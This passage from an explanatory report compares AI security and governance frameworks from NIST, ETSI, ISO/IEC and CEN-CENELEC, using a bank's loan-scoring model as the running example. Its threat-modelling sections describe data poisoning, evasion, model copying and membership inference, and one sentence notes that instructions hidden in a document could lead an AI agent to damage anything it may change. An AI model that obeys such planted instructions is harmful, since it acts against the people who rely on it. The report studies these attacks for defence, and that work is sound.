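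It is harder to say how often any of this happens. NIST's roadmap lists case studies and methods for measuring the framework's effectiveness as future work. A supplier's statement that it uses the AI RMF is therefore weak evidence that its system is safer than a competitor's.

### Whether anyone can audit it

The AI RMF is arguably too loose to audit. The user picks the subcategories, metrics, thresholds and risk tolerance, so two auditors reviewing the same loan model might disagree about whether the bank had followed the framework, and each could find support in NIST's text.

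NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as not specific to any sector or use, and flexible enough for organisations of all sizes. An error rate that suits a music recommender would be unacceptable in a hospital, so a framework with one set of numbers would not work for both.

The reply defends NIST well, but it doesn't help a lender decide whether to trust this particular model. The lender needs the numbers that NIST left out, and can get them only from the bank, a profile or the contract. With those numbers, an auditor can check much of the work, including whether the bank set its limits before testing, whether the model met them, and whether anyone acted if it later stopped meeting them. The contract should also specify version 1.0 of the framework, because NIST is revising it.

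This kind of audit can't show that the limits were strict enough. If the supplier is a national bank, its examiners may question the limits. A software company selling the same model may have no such supervisor, in which case its customers will have to judge the limits themselves.

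## Meeting the security requirements of ETSI and NIST

Under Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF, the bank evaluates the security of its loan model and documents the results. EN 304 223 is much more detailed, with 72 provisions that range from training staff to deleting the model at the end of its life. NIST is also developing more specific security guidance, but in several separate documents at different stages of completion.

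### From a British code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 grew out of guidelines for secure AI development, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with its US counterpart in 2023, and the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. Hundreds of organisations and government departments in more than 20 countries commented on the two documents, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI's committee on securing AI then turned them into a specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, which became the European Standard in December.

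The standard still shows traces of this history. Its definition of end-users mentions expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers. A provision on cleaning data refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open-source models, but that clause covers infrastructure and contains no such rules. The intended reference is probably the next clause, on supply chains. Anyone writing a compliance plan should check the standard's cross-references.

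The provisions have the same wording in the specification and the European Standard, but ETSI changed the status of the documents they refer to. In TS 104 223, ETSI had listed 21 outside documents as normative references, "necessary for the application" of the specification. They included ISO/IEC 27001 (the main international standard for managing information security), the AI RMF, and guidance from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. A reader could have wondered whether the bank had to follow Amazon's advice on cloud computing to conform. The European Standard lists all 21 as informative, so the bank clearly does not have to follow that advice.

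This is a good reason to update contracts that still cite TS 104 223. A January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a UK public-sector news site, said that the government would soon align the British code with the European Standard.

### Five phases and 13 principles

The standard covers five phases of an AI system's life cycle and assigns most of the work to three roles. Developers create or adapt the model, System Operators run it, and Data Custodians control the data it uses. The bank has all three roles. A lender that buys the model and runs it unchanged is a System Operator, and it probably becomes a Developer too if it retrains the model on its own customers' data.

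The table counts the provisions that contain at least one "shall" and those that contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
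| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
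| Total | | 49 | 23 |

The requirements are concentrated in familiar corporate security work such as keeping an inventory, controlling access and vetting suppliers. Only four of the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain a "shall". The committee may have hesitated to make the newer work compulsory because companies have decades of practice with inventories and far less with testing AI.

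The counts don't measure effort. The bank could write a policy on reporting vulnerabilities in a week, while the single requirement to withstand attacks might keep a team busy for as long as the model is in use.

The refused applicant does not clearly fit any of the standard's categories. End-users are people who use the system, which for this model mostly means loan officers. ETSI defines "affected entities" as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, but a refused applicant is directly affected. The wording is probably a drafting slip, and it has little practical effect because the only provision that benefits affected entities is a recommendation to help them during and after a security incident.

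### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what they would gain, preferably while the design can still change. Under provision 5.1.3-1, the bank *shall* analyse threats and manage security risks. Its threat modelling *should* include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI. The provision gives three examples:

- Data poisoning, in which someone slips malicious data into the training set.
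- Model inversion, in which someone uses the model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the training data.
- Membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a bank, this could reveal that the person once had a loan there.

The bank could start by listing what is worth attacking: its repayment records, the data feed from the credit bureaus, the model file, and the interface through which other lenders request scores. For each item, it could then write down the likely attackers, their access, and the damage they could do.

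The most likely attack on a credit score probably comes from an applicant, or a broker acting for many applicants, who learns which answers on the form lead to approval. Security researchers call this evasion. It isn't one of the three examples, but the separate requirement to withstand adversarial attacks covers it. A bank that treated the examples as a complete list would overlook this threat.

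Next, the bank chooses controls. Because it offers the model through an interface, the standard requires it to apply controls against attacks made through that interface, and suggests limiting how fast users can send queries. If copying the model took 100,000 queries (an invented figure), a limit of 50 a day per account would make copying it take more than five years. But somebody with 100 accounts would need only 20 days, so the bank should also look for accounts that behave alike. The standard lets an operator weigh the cost of such controls against its own risk tolerance.

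The bank has to repeat the exercise when a new setting or configuration creates security risks. If it finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the lenders who run the model, and they must tell their end-users. A buyer can therefore ask for the list of unresolved threats, and should be suspicious if the list is empty, because the standard acknowledges that AI systems remain riskier even after an organisation has applied controls.

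### Where the training data came from

Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained training data, where it came from and how the model uses it, but only for data from public sources. The requirement exists because someone may have poisoned the data, and developers tend to discover this only after training, if at all.

Most of the loan model's data is private, consisting of the bank's own repayment records and credit bureau files, so the provision would apply only to extras such as published unemployment figures. For the private data, the bank shall keep an audit trail of how it manages its datasets, and shall have tools to track and authenticate them. But documenting the sources of training data in general is only a "should" (provision 5.2.4-1.1).

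This leaves a gap, because poisoned data can also come from inside a bank. An employee who can edit repayment records could mark defaulted loans as repaid for a certain type of borrower, and the next version of the model would learn that such borrowers are good risks. A buyer concerned about this should ask for the history of the private data as well, even though the standard doesn't clearly require it.

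For public data, the standard recommends recording "at a minimum" the source and the date and time of collection. This takes little effort and can save a lot of work. If a statistics office announced that somebody had tampered with its wage data between 3 and 10 March, a bank that had recorded its download dates could find out in minutes whether it had a bad copy. Without those dates, it might have to retrain the model to be safe.

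The standard is stricter about the finished model. It requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they supply to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A lender can compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the one the bank published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but the model could still have been trained on poisoned data.

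### Testing before release

As developer, the bank must test every model it releases as part of a security assessment before anyone uses it. Whoever operates the model must test it again before deployment, with the developer's support, so a lender that buys the model can't rely entirely on the bank's tests. A separate supply-chain provision (5.2.3-3) requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

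The lender buying the system has a duty to repeat the bank's evaluations. This may be difficult because the bank is advised but not required to share its test findings, so the lender may never have seen them. The lender can solve this by making the results, test data and test software part of the purchase agreement.

Independent security testing is also only a recommendation. The bank's own engineers know the model best, but they probably share the assumptions that went into it. If they assumed that applicants wouldn't lie about how long they had lived at an address, they may not think to test for that. Outside testers cost more and need time to understand lending. The expense is easy to justify for a model that decides on thousands of loans, and a buyer can require outside testing by contract.

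Developers should also check that outputs don't help people reverse-engineer the model. In lending, the more precise the reasons in a refusal letter, the more an attacker learns about how the score works. US law requires the bank to give specific reasons, so it has to test how much the letters reveal.

EN 304 223 sets no pass mark for withstanding attacks, so the bank has to set its own. It might give testers who know only what an ordinary applicant knows 1,000 attempts to turn a refusal into an approval by changing answers that the bank doesn't verify. The model would pass if no more than five attempts succeeded. An assessor could check that result, but couldn't use the standard to judge whether five was too many.

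### Monitoring after release

Once the model is running, the operator shall log system and user actions and *should* analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. Both operator and developer *should* monitor the model's performance over time. A bank could therefore conform by keeping logs that nobody reads.

Such a bank would miss a lot. Suppose the model usually approves 60% of applicants from a certain broker, and that rate rises to 85% within a month. The broker may have found better customers or learned how to game the form. The logs can help the bank find out which, but only if somebody looks at them.

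Monitoring may need to be required rather than only recommended. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If NIST is right about the security model, some of the provisions that ETSI made optional are among the most important in its standard.

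Retraining raises a similar problem. The bank should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but this too is optional. An assessor could reasonably argue that a retrained model sent to other lenders is a newly released model, which the bank shall test. A contract could prevent this dispute by requiring the full set of tests for every retrained version.

### What the guide adds

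EN 304 223 is only 16 pages long and explains little. For each provision, ETSI's 74-page *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) describes the threat, suggests measures and lists further reading. It applies the provisions to four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detection system, a provider of large language models, and an openly available language model. ETSI wrote the guide for TS 104 223, but it remains useful for EN 304 223 because the provisions are the same.

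Of the guide's scenarios, fraud detection is the closest match for the loan model, since both use patterns in financial data to sort cases. For that scenario, the guide suggests teaching staff about poisoning, evasion, model copying, attacks that reveal private data, and attacks through suppliers. For training in threat modelling, it recommends two public collections of attacks and defences, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. The match is imperfect because the fraud system looks only at transactions and deliberately avoids inferring personal characteristics, while a credit score is a judgement about a person.

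The guide also interprets some of the standard's vaguer language. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to weekly where the risk is high, and quarterly or annually where it is low. More importantly, the guide describes the recommendations as things that organisations follow "unless they are not appropriate", for instance because of the type of model. On this reading, a bank that doesn't use independent testers should have a reason. It would still conform without one, but a buyer could fairly ask how it decided which recommendations to skip.

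The suggested measures are optional, and an organisation can meet the provisions in other ways. A supplier who claims to "comply with TR 104 128" is therefore claiming to comply with a set of examples. The guide can help people write a test plan, but it doesn't explain how to verify that an organisation has met each provision.

### What an assessor would ask to see

ETSI left verification to TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to the Wired-Gov notice. A buyer given a certificate that cites TS 104 216 should ask which version the assessor used and when ETSI published it.

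Even without that document, an assessor can work from the provisions. The table lists reasonable requests for the four areas covered above, some of which go beyond what the standard requires.

| Area | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The threat model, its revision dates and the list of unresolved threats | The bank changed the model after the last revision |
| Training data | An inventory of datasets with sources, dates and versions, and a list of who can edit them | Public data without a collection date |
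| Testing | The attacks tried, the limits set in advance, the results, and who employed the testers | Results for a different version from the one on sale |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts and notes of what staff did about them | Months of logs and not a single investigation |

The assessor should also speak to the people involved. If a loan officer has never heard of the model's limitations, that is good evidence that the bank hasn't met the requirement to give end-users guidance on them, even if the guidance is well written.

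A one-time assessment gives little information about a model that the bank retrains every year. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuing conformity assessment. When announcing it, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and new data. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security.

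Two ETSI chairs differ on how much a buyer should trust a supplier who passes such an assessment. Mueck (2026), writing as chair of ETSI's board in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, says only that compliance assures users that the maker has taken key design principles into account, which is better than trusting a vaguely documented product. This seems right. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee behind the standard, went much further in the press release from ETSI (2026), which says organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. A standard without a pass mark can't justify full confidence, because a bank could carry out every required activity and still sell a model that a determined amateur could fool.

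### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Two testers can report on "evasion attacks" and mean different things. NIST publishes a taxonomy, a classified list with definitions, to give people who build, test and attack machine learning a common language. ETSI refers to it in both EN 304 223 and the guide. However, EN 304 223 cites the 2023 edition, even though NIST had already published a newer one, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025.

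The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An applicant who games the loan form attacks the model while it is in use, wants an undeserved approval, controls only his own answers, and perhaps knows only whether earlier applications succeeded. A dishonest employee who edits repayment records attacks during training and may know a great deal about the model.

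These distinctions make test results much easier to compare. Withstanding 1,000 attacks is more impressive if the testers had a complete copy of the model than if they were guessing. A contract can use the taxonomy to specify which attacks the testers try and how much they know beforehand. The number of acceptable failures has to come from another source, because the taxonomy contains definitions and possible defences but no requirements.

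NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), keeps the same general structure and also covers current challenges in securing AI systems. It focuses on agentic systems, which take actions with some independence, and adds an index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). Writers of other documents can use the indexes to cite individual entries.

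The loan model only produces a score, so the 2025 edition should suit the bank for now. The new draft would matter more if the bank used an AI agent to collect documents from applicants and update their files. An attacker might then hide instructions in a document, and an agent that followed them could damage anything it had permission to change.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

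NIST is also adapting two of its general cybersecurity documents to AI. The first is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that is separate from the AI RMF despite the similar name. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 as IR 8596 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It has three focus areas:

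- *Secure* covers protecting the components of AI systems, such as the loan model and its data.
- *Defend* covers using AI for cyber defence, for example to spot intruders in the bank's network.
- *Thwart* covers resisting attackers who use AI themselves, perhaps to write convincing emails to the bank's staff.

Only the first area overlaps much with EN 304 223. A bank that had never built an AI model would have little use for the ETSI standard, but would still need to prepare for attackers who use AI.

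The second document is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are specific safeguards such as limiting who can open a file. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular type of system. NIST is preparing overlays for predictive, generative and agentic AI. The bank's loan model is predictive, and an overlay for such models might extend an ordinary rule on file access to the training data and the model file.

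In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for this work, said she expected the profile that summer, subject to approval, along with a draft overlay for predictive AI (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*). A draft for agentic systems was due by early autumn, and NIST planned to finalise the guidance by 2027. These dates were targets, so anyone citing these documents should check their current status on NIST's website. Pillitteri also said that NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI, and that companies should add to their existing security rather than replace it.

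### How the two approaches compare

| | EN 304 223 | NIST taxonomy | Cyber AI Profile | Control overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security of AI systems from design to disposal | Attacks on machine learning, and defences | Securing AI, defending with AI, resisting attackers who use AI | Security of predictive, generative and agentic AI |
| Form | 72 provisions | Classes and definitions | Outcomes from the Cybersecurity Framework, applied to AI | Controls selected from SP 800-53 and adapted |
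| Force | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | A vocabulary, with nothing to comply with | Voluntary | Voluntary for most companies; federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53 |
| Who checks | The organisation, or an assessor it or its customer chooses | Nobody | The organisation | Assessors of federal systems; elsewhere, the organisation |
| Latest status | Final, December 2025 | 2025 edition final; new draft open for comment until 18 December 2026 | Preliminary draft, December 2025; next version expected in summer 2026 | Drafts expected from summer 2026, final versions by 2027 |

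EN 304 223 is the easiest of these to use in a contract, because it is final and its provisions are numbered. A lender can require the bank to meet all 49 provisions that contain "shall", and can make some of the recommendations compulsory too, such as 5.2.5-2.1 on independent testers and 5.4.2-2 on analysing logs. The contract can take its definitions of attacks from the taxonomy, and the lender and the bank can agree on the pass marks.

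The overlays could eventually become the stricter of the two approaches, at least for organisations that work with the US government. SP 800-53's companion, SP 800-53A, sets out what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test for each control. Federal agencies have used such assessments for years and can pass requirements on to their suppliers. Until NIST finalises the overlays, though, a contract that requires "NIST's AI security controls" refers to a draft that NIST may still change, so the buyer should name the draft and its date or list the controls it wants.

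## Reusing work across NIST, ETSI and ISO/IEC documents

If a bank sells its loan model widely, one lender may want evidence under the AI RMF, another may want evidence under EN 304 223, and a third may want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These documents cover many of the same topics, partly because their writers borrow from one another, so the bank can reuse much of its work. But a record that fully satisfies one document may only partly satisfy another.

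### Vocabulary, risk and management

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning model" and describes the stages of an AI system's life. Other standards depend on it. For example, it is the normative reference of ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements*, so an auditor has to read 42001 with those definitions in mind.

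ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk and overlaps heavily with the AI RMF. INCITS, a US standards organisation for information technology, published *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), which matches the Govern function to clauses on leadership, responsibilities, resources and evaluation. A bank that has worked through the AI RMF has probably done much of what 23894 recommends. It can't get a certificate for this, because 23894 contains no requirements. Such guidance can't give a presumption of conformity in the EU either, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief in which staff of the Commission's Joint Research Centre gave their own views.

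ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it runs its AI work. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, and an outside auditor can certify that it meets the requirements. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), covers the bodies that do the certifying. An annex to 42001 lists controls, and each organisation selects the ones it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. A buyer should ask for the organisation's list of selected and excluded controls along with the certificate.

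### How wording moves from one body to another

NIST took several definitions in the AI RMF, including those of reliability, accuracy and robustness, from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification of trustworthiness terms. ETSI took its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989. Its definitions of inference, machine learning model and prediction also match that document, though ETSI doesn't mark them as borrowed. ETSI also has its own terminology document, TS 104 050, which Cadzow (2025) describes as aligned with CEN and ISO.

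A citation is weaker evidence of shared content than a copied definition. ETSI lists relevant publications under most of the 13 principles in EN 304 223. It lists the AI RMF, a framework for managing risk, only under the principle on staff awareness and not under the one on managing risks. Next to it is a 2022 draft of the framework that NIST has since replaced. A supplier would be wrong to argue that EN 304 223 "incorporates" the AI RMF just because the standard cites it.

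CEN can also adopt an ISO standard in full, under agreements that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. In January 2024 the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard to become harmonised as a result. Adoption alone couldn't achieve that, because the Commission had requested a different document. An "EN" in front of "ISO/IEC 42001" therefore doesn't show a buyer that the standard carries a presumption of conformity.

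Standards bodies can also change wording they borrow. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC adapted the definition of quality from ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management. In ISO 9000, quality depends on how well a product meets requirements, which include what customers expect. The draft defines it as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". If the loan model rarely approves anyone who defaults but has none of the logs that the AI Act requires, it could please the lenders who buy it and have high quality under ISO 9000, but fail the draft's definition.

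The same CEN-CENELEC draft takes "machine learning model" from ISO/IEC 22989 but "AI system" from the AI Act, so its definition of an AI system differs from the one in ETSI's standard. ETSI's definition covers an engineered system that generates outputs such as decisions for objectives set by humans. The AI Act's definition also requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs. For example, a loan officer might write a scoring table by hand that gives an applicant 20 points for a steady job and 10 for a savings account, then have it programmed into a computer. The resulting program arguably fits ETSI's definition, but it infers nothing, so it probably falls outside the Act's.

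In its March 2026 slides, NIST compared four definitions of an AI system, including its own and the one in ISO/IEC 22989, and concluded that there is no perfectly crisp distinction. Even if that is right, a company still needs to know which definition its contract uses.

### The zero draft on documentation

Most of this borrowing happens after a document is finished, but NIST's Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025, produces text designed for other bodies to take over. NIST's reasons are that AI standards need to arrive faster, before governance frameworks fragment, and that they need input from people who don't usually sit on standards committees. NIST chose the two pilot topics, documentation and testing, partly to limit overlap with existing projects.

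The first full draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) came out in July 2026. It follows ISO/IEC style, including the fixed meanings of "shall" and "should". It contains one template for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight fields, covering topics such as intended use, training, evaluation and governance.

Only one of the eight fields is compulsory, the one that identifies the model. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. If the bank publishes test results, it has to put them in the evaluation field. But it could publish little more than the model's name and version number and still meet the template's requirements.

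Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates loose to suit every kind of organisation and let anyone write a stricter profile. A profile can make optional fields compulsory or add new ones, but it can't relax the template. A group of lenders could write a profile that requires error rates for every credit model they buy. The draft includes a more detailed default profile, which organisations can modify or replace.

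The draft's scope is also narrow. NIST considered covering whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting the draft to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST at least to name the subject as future work. The July draft does so, but still leaves out systems on the grounds that documentation practices for them are less mature.

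The objection seems right for lending. The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. If the bank refuses everyone who scores below 620, that cut-off decides who gets a loan, but the template for models doesn't cover it because it is part of the surrounding system.

A supplier who claims in 2026 to follow "the NIST documentation standard" is following a draft, on which NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. NIST will next submit a revised version, possibly the final one, to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose the text as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, the members of SC 42 can rewrite the text, a process in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

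The second zero draft, on testing, is further behind. NIST asked for comments on an outline by September 2025 and had still published only that outline at the end of July 2026. NIST plans a general framework that complements ISO/IEC's testing standards and leaves out specific test methods, so the draft is unlikely to give the bank pass marks.

### One test report under three documents

A crosswalk is supposed to help the bank reuse its records. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for the AI RMF, most of them written by outsiders, such as the one Microsoft provided for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST checks that each accurately reflects the AI RMF, but warns that a listing doesn't mean either document fully covers the other. The list has no crosswalk for EN 304 223, so the bank has to match that standard to its records itself.

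For example, the loan model's test report covers a run on 20,000 old applications, a trial in two branches, 1,000 attacks on the model and a comparison of approvals between groups (the figures are invented). The table uses the Microsoft crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001. Clause numbers starting with B refer to guidance on the controls with the same numbers under A.

| Part of the report | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 304 223 | What it leaves open |
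|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, metrics and tools | Measure 2.1 | B.6.2.4 (verification and validation), B.6.2.7 (technical documentation) and others | 5.1.2-3 (audit trail), in part | Whether these were the right metrics |
| How well the score predicts repayment | Measure 2.5 | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.7 and others | Little, apart from known limitations (5.2.4-1.1) | How accurate is accurate enough |
| Results from the two branches | Measure 2.3 | B.7.4 (data quality), B.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) | 5.2.5-2 (testing before deployment), if the trial covered security | Whether other branches are similar |
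| Results of the attacks | Measure 2.7 | Seven clauses, none of them B.6.2.4 | 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 (security testing) | How many attacks may succeed |
| Approvals by group | Measure 2.11 | B.5.4 and B.5.5 (impact on individuals and society) | Nothing | How large a gap is acceptable |

The report is good evidence for the AI RMF, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the results. To show that, the bank needs the signed decision under Manage 1.1.

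An auditor for 42001 would want more than the report, because one thorough report on this model doesn't show that the bank would test the next one. According to Cyberday's *AI system verification and validation*, a software vendor's paraphrase, control A.6.2.4 calls for documented procedures for verification and validation and criteria for when and how to use them.

Only the attacks and the related material are of much use for EN 304 223. A lender that buys the model still has its own duty to test, even with the report. The comparison of groups, which may matter most to a refused applicant, doesn't address any of the standard's provisions.

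### Where matching fails

The crosswalk for 42001 needs checking before anyone relies on it. NIST hosts a version that maps the AI RMF to the final draft of 42001 instead of the published standard. This version labels clause B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. It matches documenting test data to a clause on communicating incidents, for no obvious reason. It leaves verification and validation out of the row on security, although a security test is a form of verification.

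Better proofreading would fix these errors, but the method also has a problem. A crosswalk shows that two clauses deal with related subjects, and readers can easily assume that meeting one means meeting the other. Clause B.5.4, on the impact of AI on individuals, appears next to Measure 2.11 on fairness, Measure 2.8 on transparency and Map 3.1 on potential benefits. If the bank read the table in reverse, starting from B.5.4, one impact assessment would seem to satisfy all three. But that assessment could describe how a refusal affects applicants without including any of the approval rates needed to check for fairness.

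Matching two clauses can also hide a difference in how much they demand. Measure 2.5 calls for the bank to demonstrate that its model is valid and reliable, while control A.6.2.4, at least in Cyberday's paraphrase, covers having procedures and criteria for testing this. A useful crosswalk would add one column for what each clause demands and another for the evidence still missing.

### Why Europe wrote EN 18286 when ISO/IEC 42001 existed

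The most important case in which matching fails involves certificates. A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it manages its AI work in an orderly way. But the auditor may have looked closely at the bank's chatbot and fraud detection and only briefly at its loan model, so anyone assessing the loan model learns little from the certificate.

In *EN 18286*, a set of slides from the certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) distinguish the two standards by what an auditor examines. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor examines the organisation and its management system. EN 18286 is the quality management standard written for the AI Act at the Commission's request, and its auditor checks whether the provider's quality management system keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act. The bank would have to name the loan model as part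 of that set and keep evidence for it from design to retirement.

There are three further arguments for a separate standard. The first, made in the Joint Research Centre brief, is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. If the loan model wrongly refuses a good applicant, the bank may lose a few hundred dollars in interest, and could rate this as minor in a risk register built around its own objectives. The applicant might lose the car she needs to get to work. The contrast is not complete, since 42001 also requires an assessment of impacts on individuals, but the two standards start from different aims.

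Another problem with reusing ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is that it lets an organisation select controls from a list. Adam Leon Smith notes that a standard written for the Act cannot leave such decisions to the provider. If the law requires something of every provider, the standard can't let some of them opt out.

Finally, 42001 doesn't cover all of the Act's duties. According to BSI's comparison, it has nothing on three parts of Article 17: a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents, and communicating with authorities. This slightly understates 42001, which has guidance on external reporting and on communicating incidents. But that guidance is general, so the bank can't use it to work out which incidents the Act counts as serious or which authority to notify.

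### The case for using the ISO text

Companies that work in many countries have good reasons to prefer one international standard. The European Files, a policy magazine, makes the general case that alignment with ISO and IEC avoids duplicated work, lowers trade barriers and helps companies comply in several jurisdictions. *EN 18286* (2026), by the certification company SGS, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as usable in any sector or region, whereas the EN 18286 standard itself is of little use to a bank's customers in Texas. Companies that took DLA Piper's forecast seriously may also have paid for 42001 partly to prepare for the AI Act.

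BSI's own comparison partly supports this case. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for scope, documentation, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation. Europe could have adopted those parts of 42001 and added a supplement for the rest. The Joint Research Centre itself suggested in its brief that a new standard could refer to some of 42001's clauses.

A supplement would have worked well for training records and internal audits, but less well for terms such as "risk" and "quality". Those terms run through the whole text, so a company would have had to remember at every clause which meaning applied. The Commission was probably right to ask for a separate standard. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft still helps companies reuse existing work. It has an annex that matches its clauses to 42001, and it doesn't require a provider that already has a quality management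 system to run a second one.

EN 18286 only partly solves the problem with certificates. BSI stresses that the standard is not a procedure for assessing a product, so a certificate still won't show how often the loan model makes mistakes. It may show even less for a company whose AI isn't high-risk, such as a maker of software that only detects fraud. "Quality" here means meeting legal requirements, and few of them apply to such a company, so BSI warns that the certified quality can become close to an empty statement. BSI sells certification, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

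### Whether the overlap is worth having

The obvious problem with overlap is repeated auditing. Suppose three customers each send an auditor to the bank for five days, and each auditor spends three of those days on the same inventories, job descriptions and training records. Together they spend nine days checking material that one auditor could have checked in three. The bank can avoid some of this repetition by keeping a single set of evidence and asking its customers to accept one another's audits, though they may refuse if their contracts cite different documents.

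Differences in how the documents define terms are harder to deal with, because better organisation doesn't remove them. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's rights. ISO 31000, the general risk guidance that ISO/IEC 23894 builds on, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A bank that uses one risk register for both would need two ratings for wrongly refusing an applicant. If it keeps only one, somebody will eventually think "low risk" means a low risk of harm to applicants when it meant a low risk to the bank's profits.

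Overlap also lets companies adopt a framework sooner. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, ISO and IEC followed with 42001 in December, and EN 18286 came out only in July 2026. A company that had waited for the European text would have spent three and a half years without a framework. Competition between documents can also help if buyers choose the one that gives them the most information, but it does harm if suppliers choose, because they have a reason to pick the least demanding one.

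A bank can also use a second document to find problems that the first one missed. EN 304 223 does not cover unequal approval rates, but the AI RMF does. The AI RMF sets no minimum record for public training data, while EN 304 223 recommends noting at least the source and date.

This benefit shrinks as the bodies borrow more from each other. If NIST, ETSI and ISO/IEC all use the same definition, a reader may think the three reached it independently, when two of them copied it from the third. NIST also contributes to many SC 42 projects, including an amendment to 22989 on generative AI and guidance on applying 42001, so NIST and ISO/IEC agree partly because the same people work on both.

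Overlap between documents is most useful in guidance, where nobody yet knows the best method and several attempts are better than one. It does the most harm when the documents define terms that decide whether a legal duty applies, such as "AI system". Until the bodies agree on common wording, the bank should note in its test report which document's definition it used for each important term.

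## Turning "robust" into a test

Under most definitions, an AI system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. The definitions differ on which changes count, and nearly all leave it to a bank, for example, to decide how much worse its loan model can perform before it is no longer robust.

### The definitions side by side

NIST takes its definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, which says a robust system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, says "under any circumstances", although ISO and IEC published both documents in 2022. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) cites 22989 and adds that the level to maintain is the one the developers intended.

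ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of the properties that make an AI system good. According to an online summary titled *ISO/IEC 25059*, robustness in this model is part of reliability and is a matter of degree.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness but doesn't define the term. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those caused by interacting with people or other systems (European Commission, *Article 15*).

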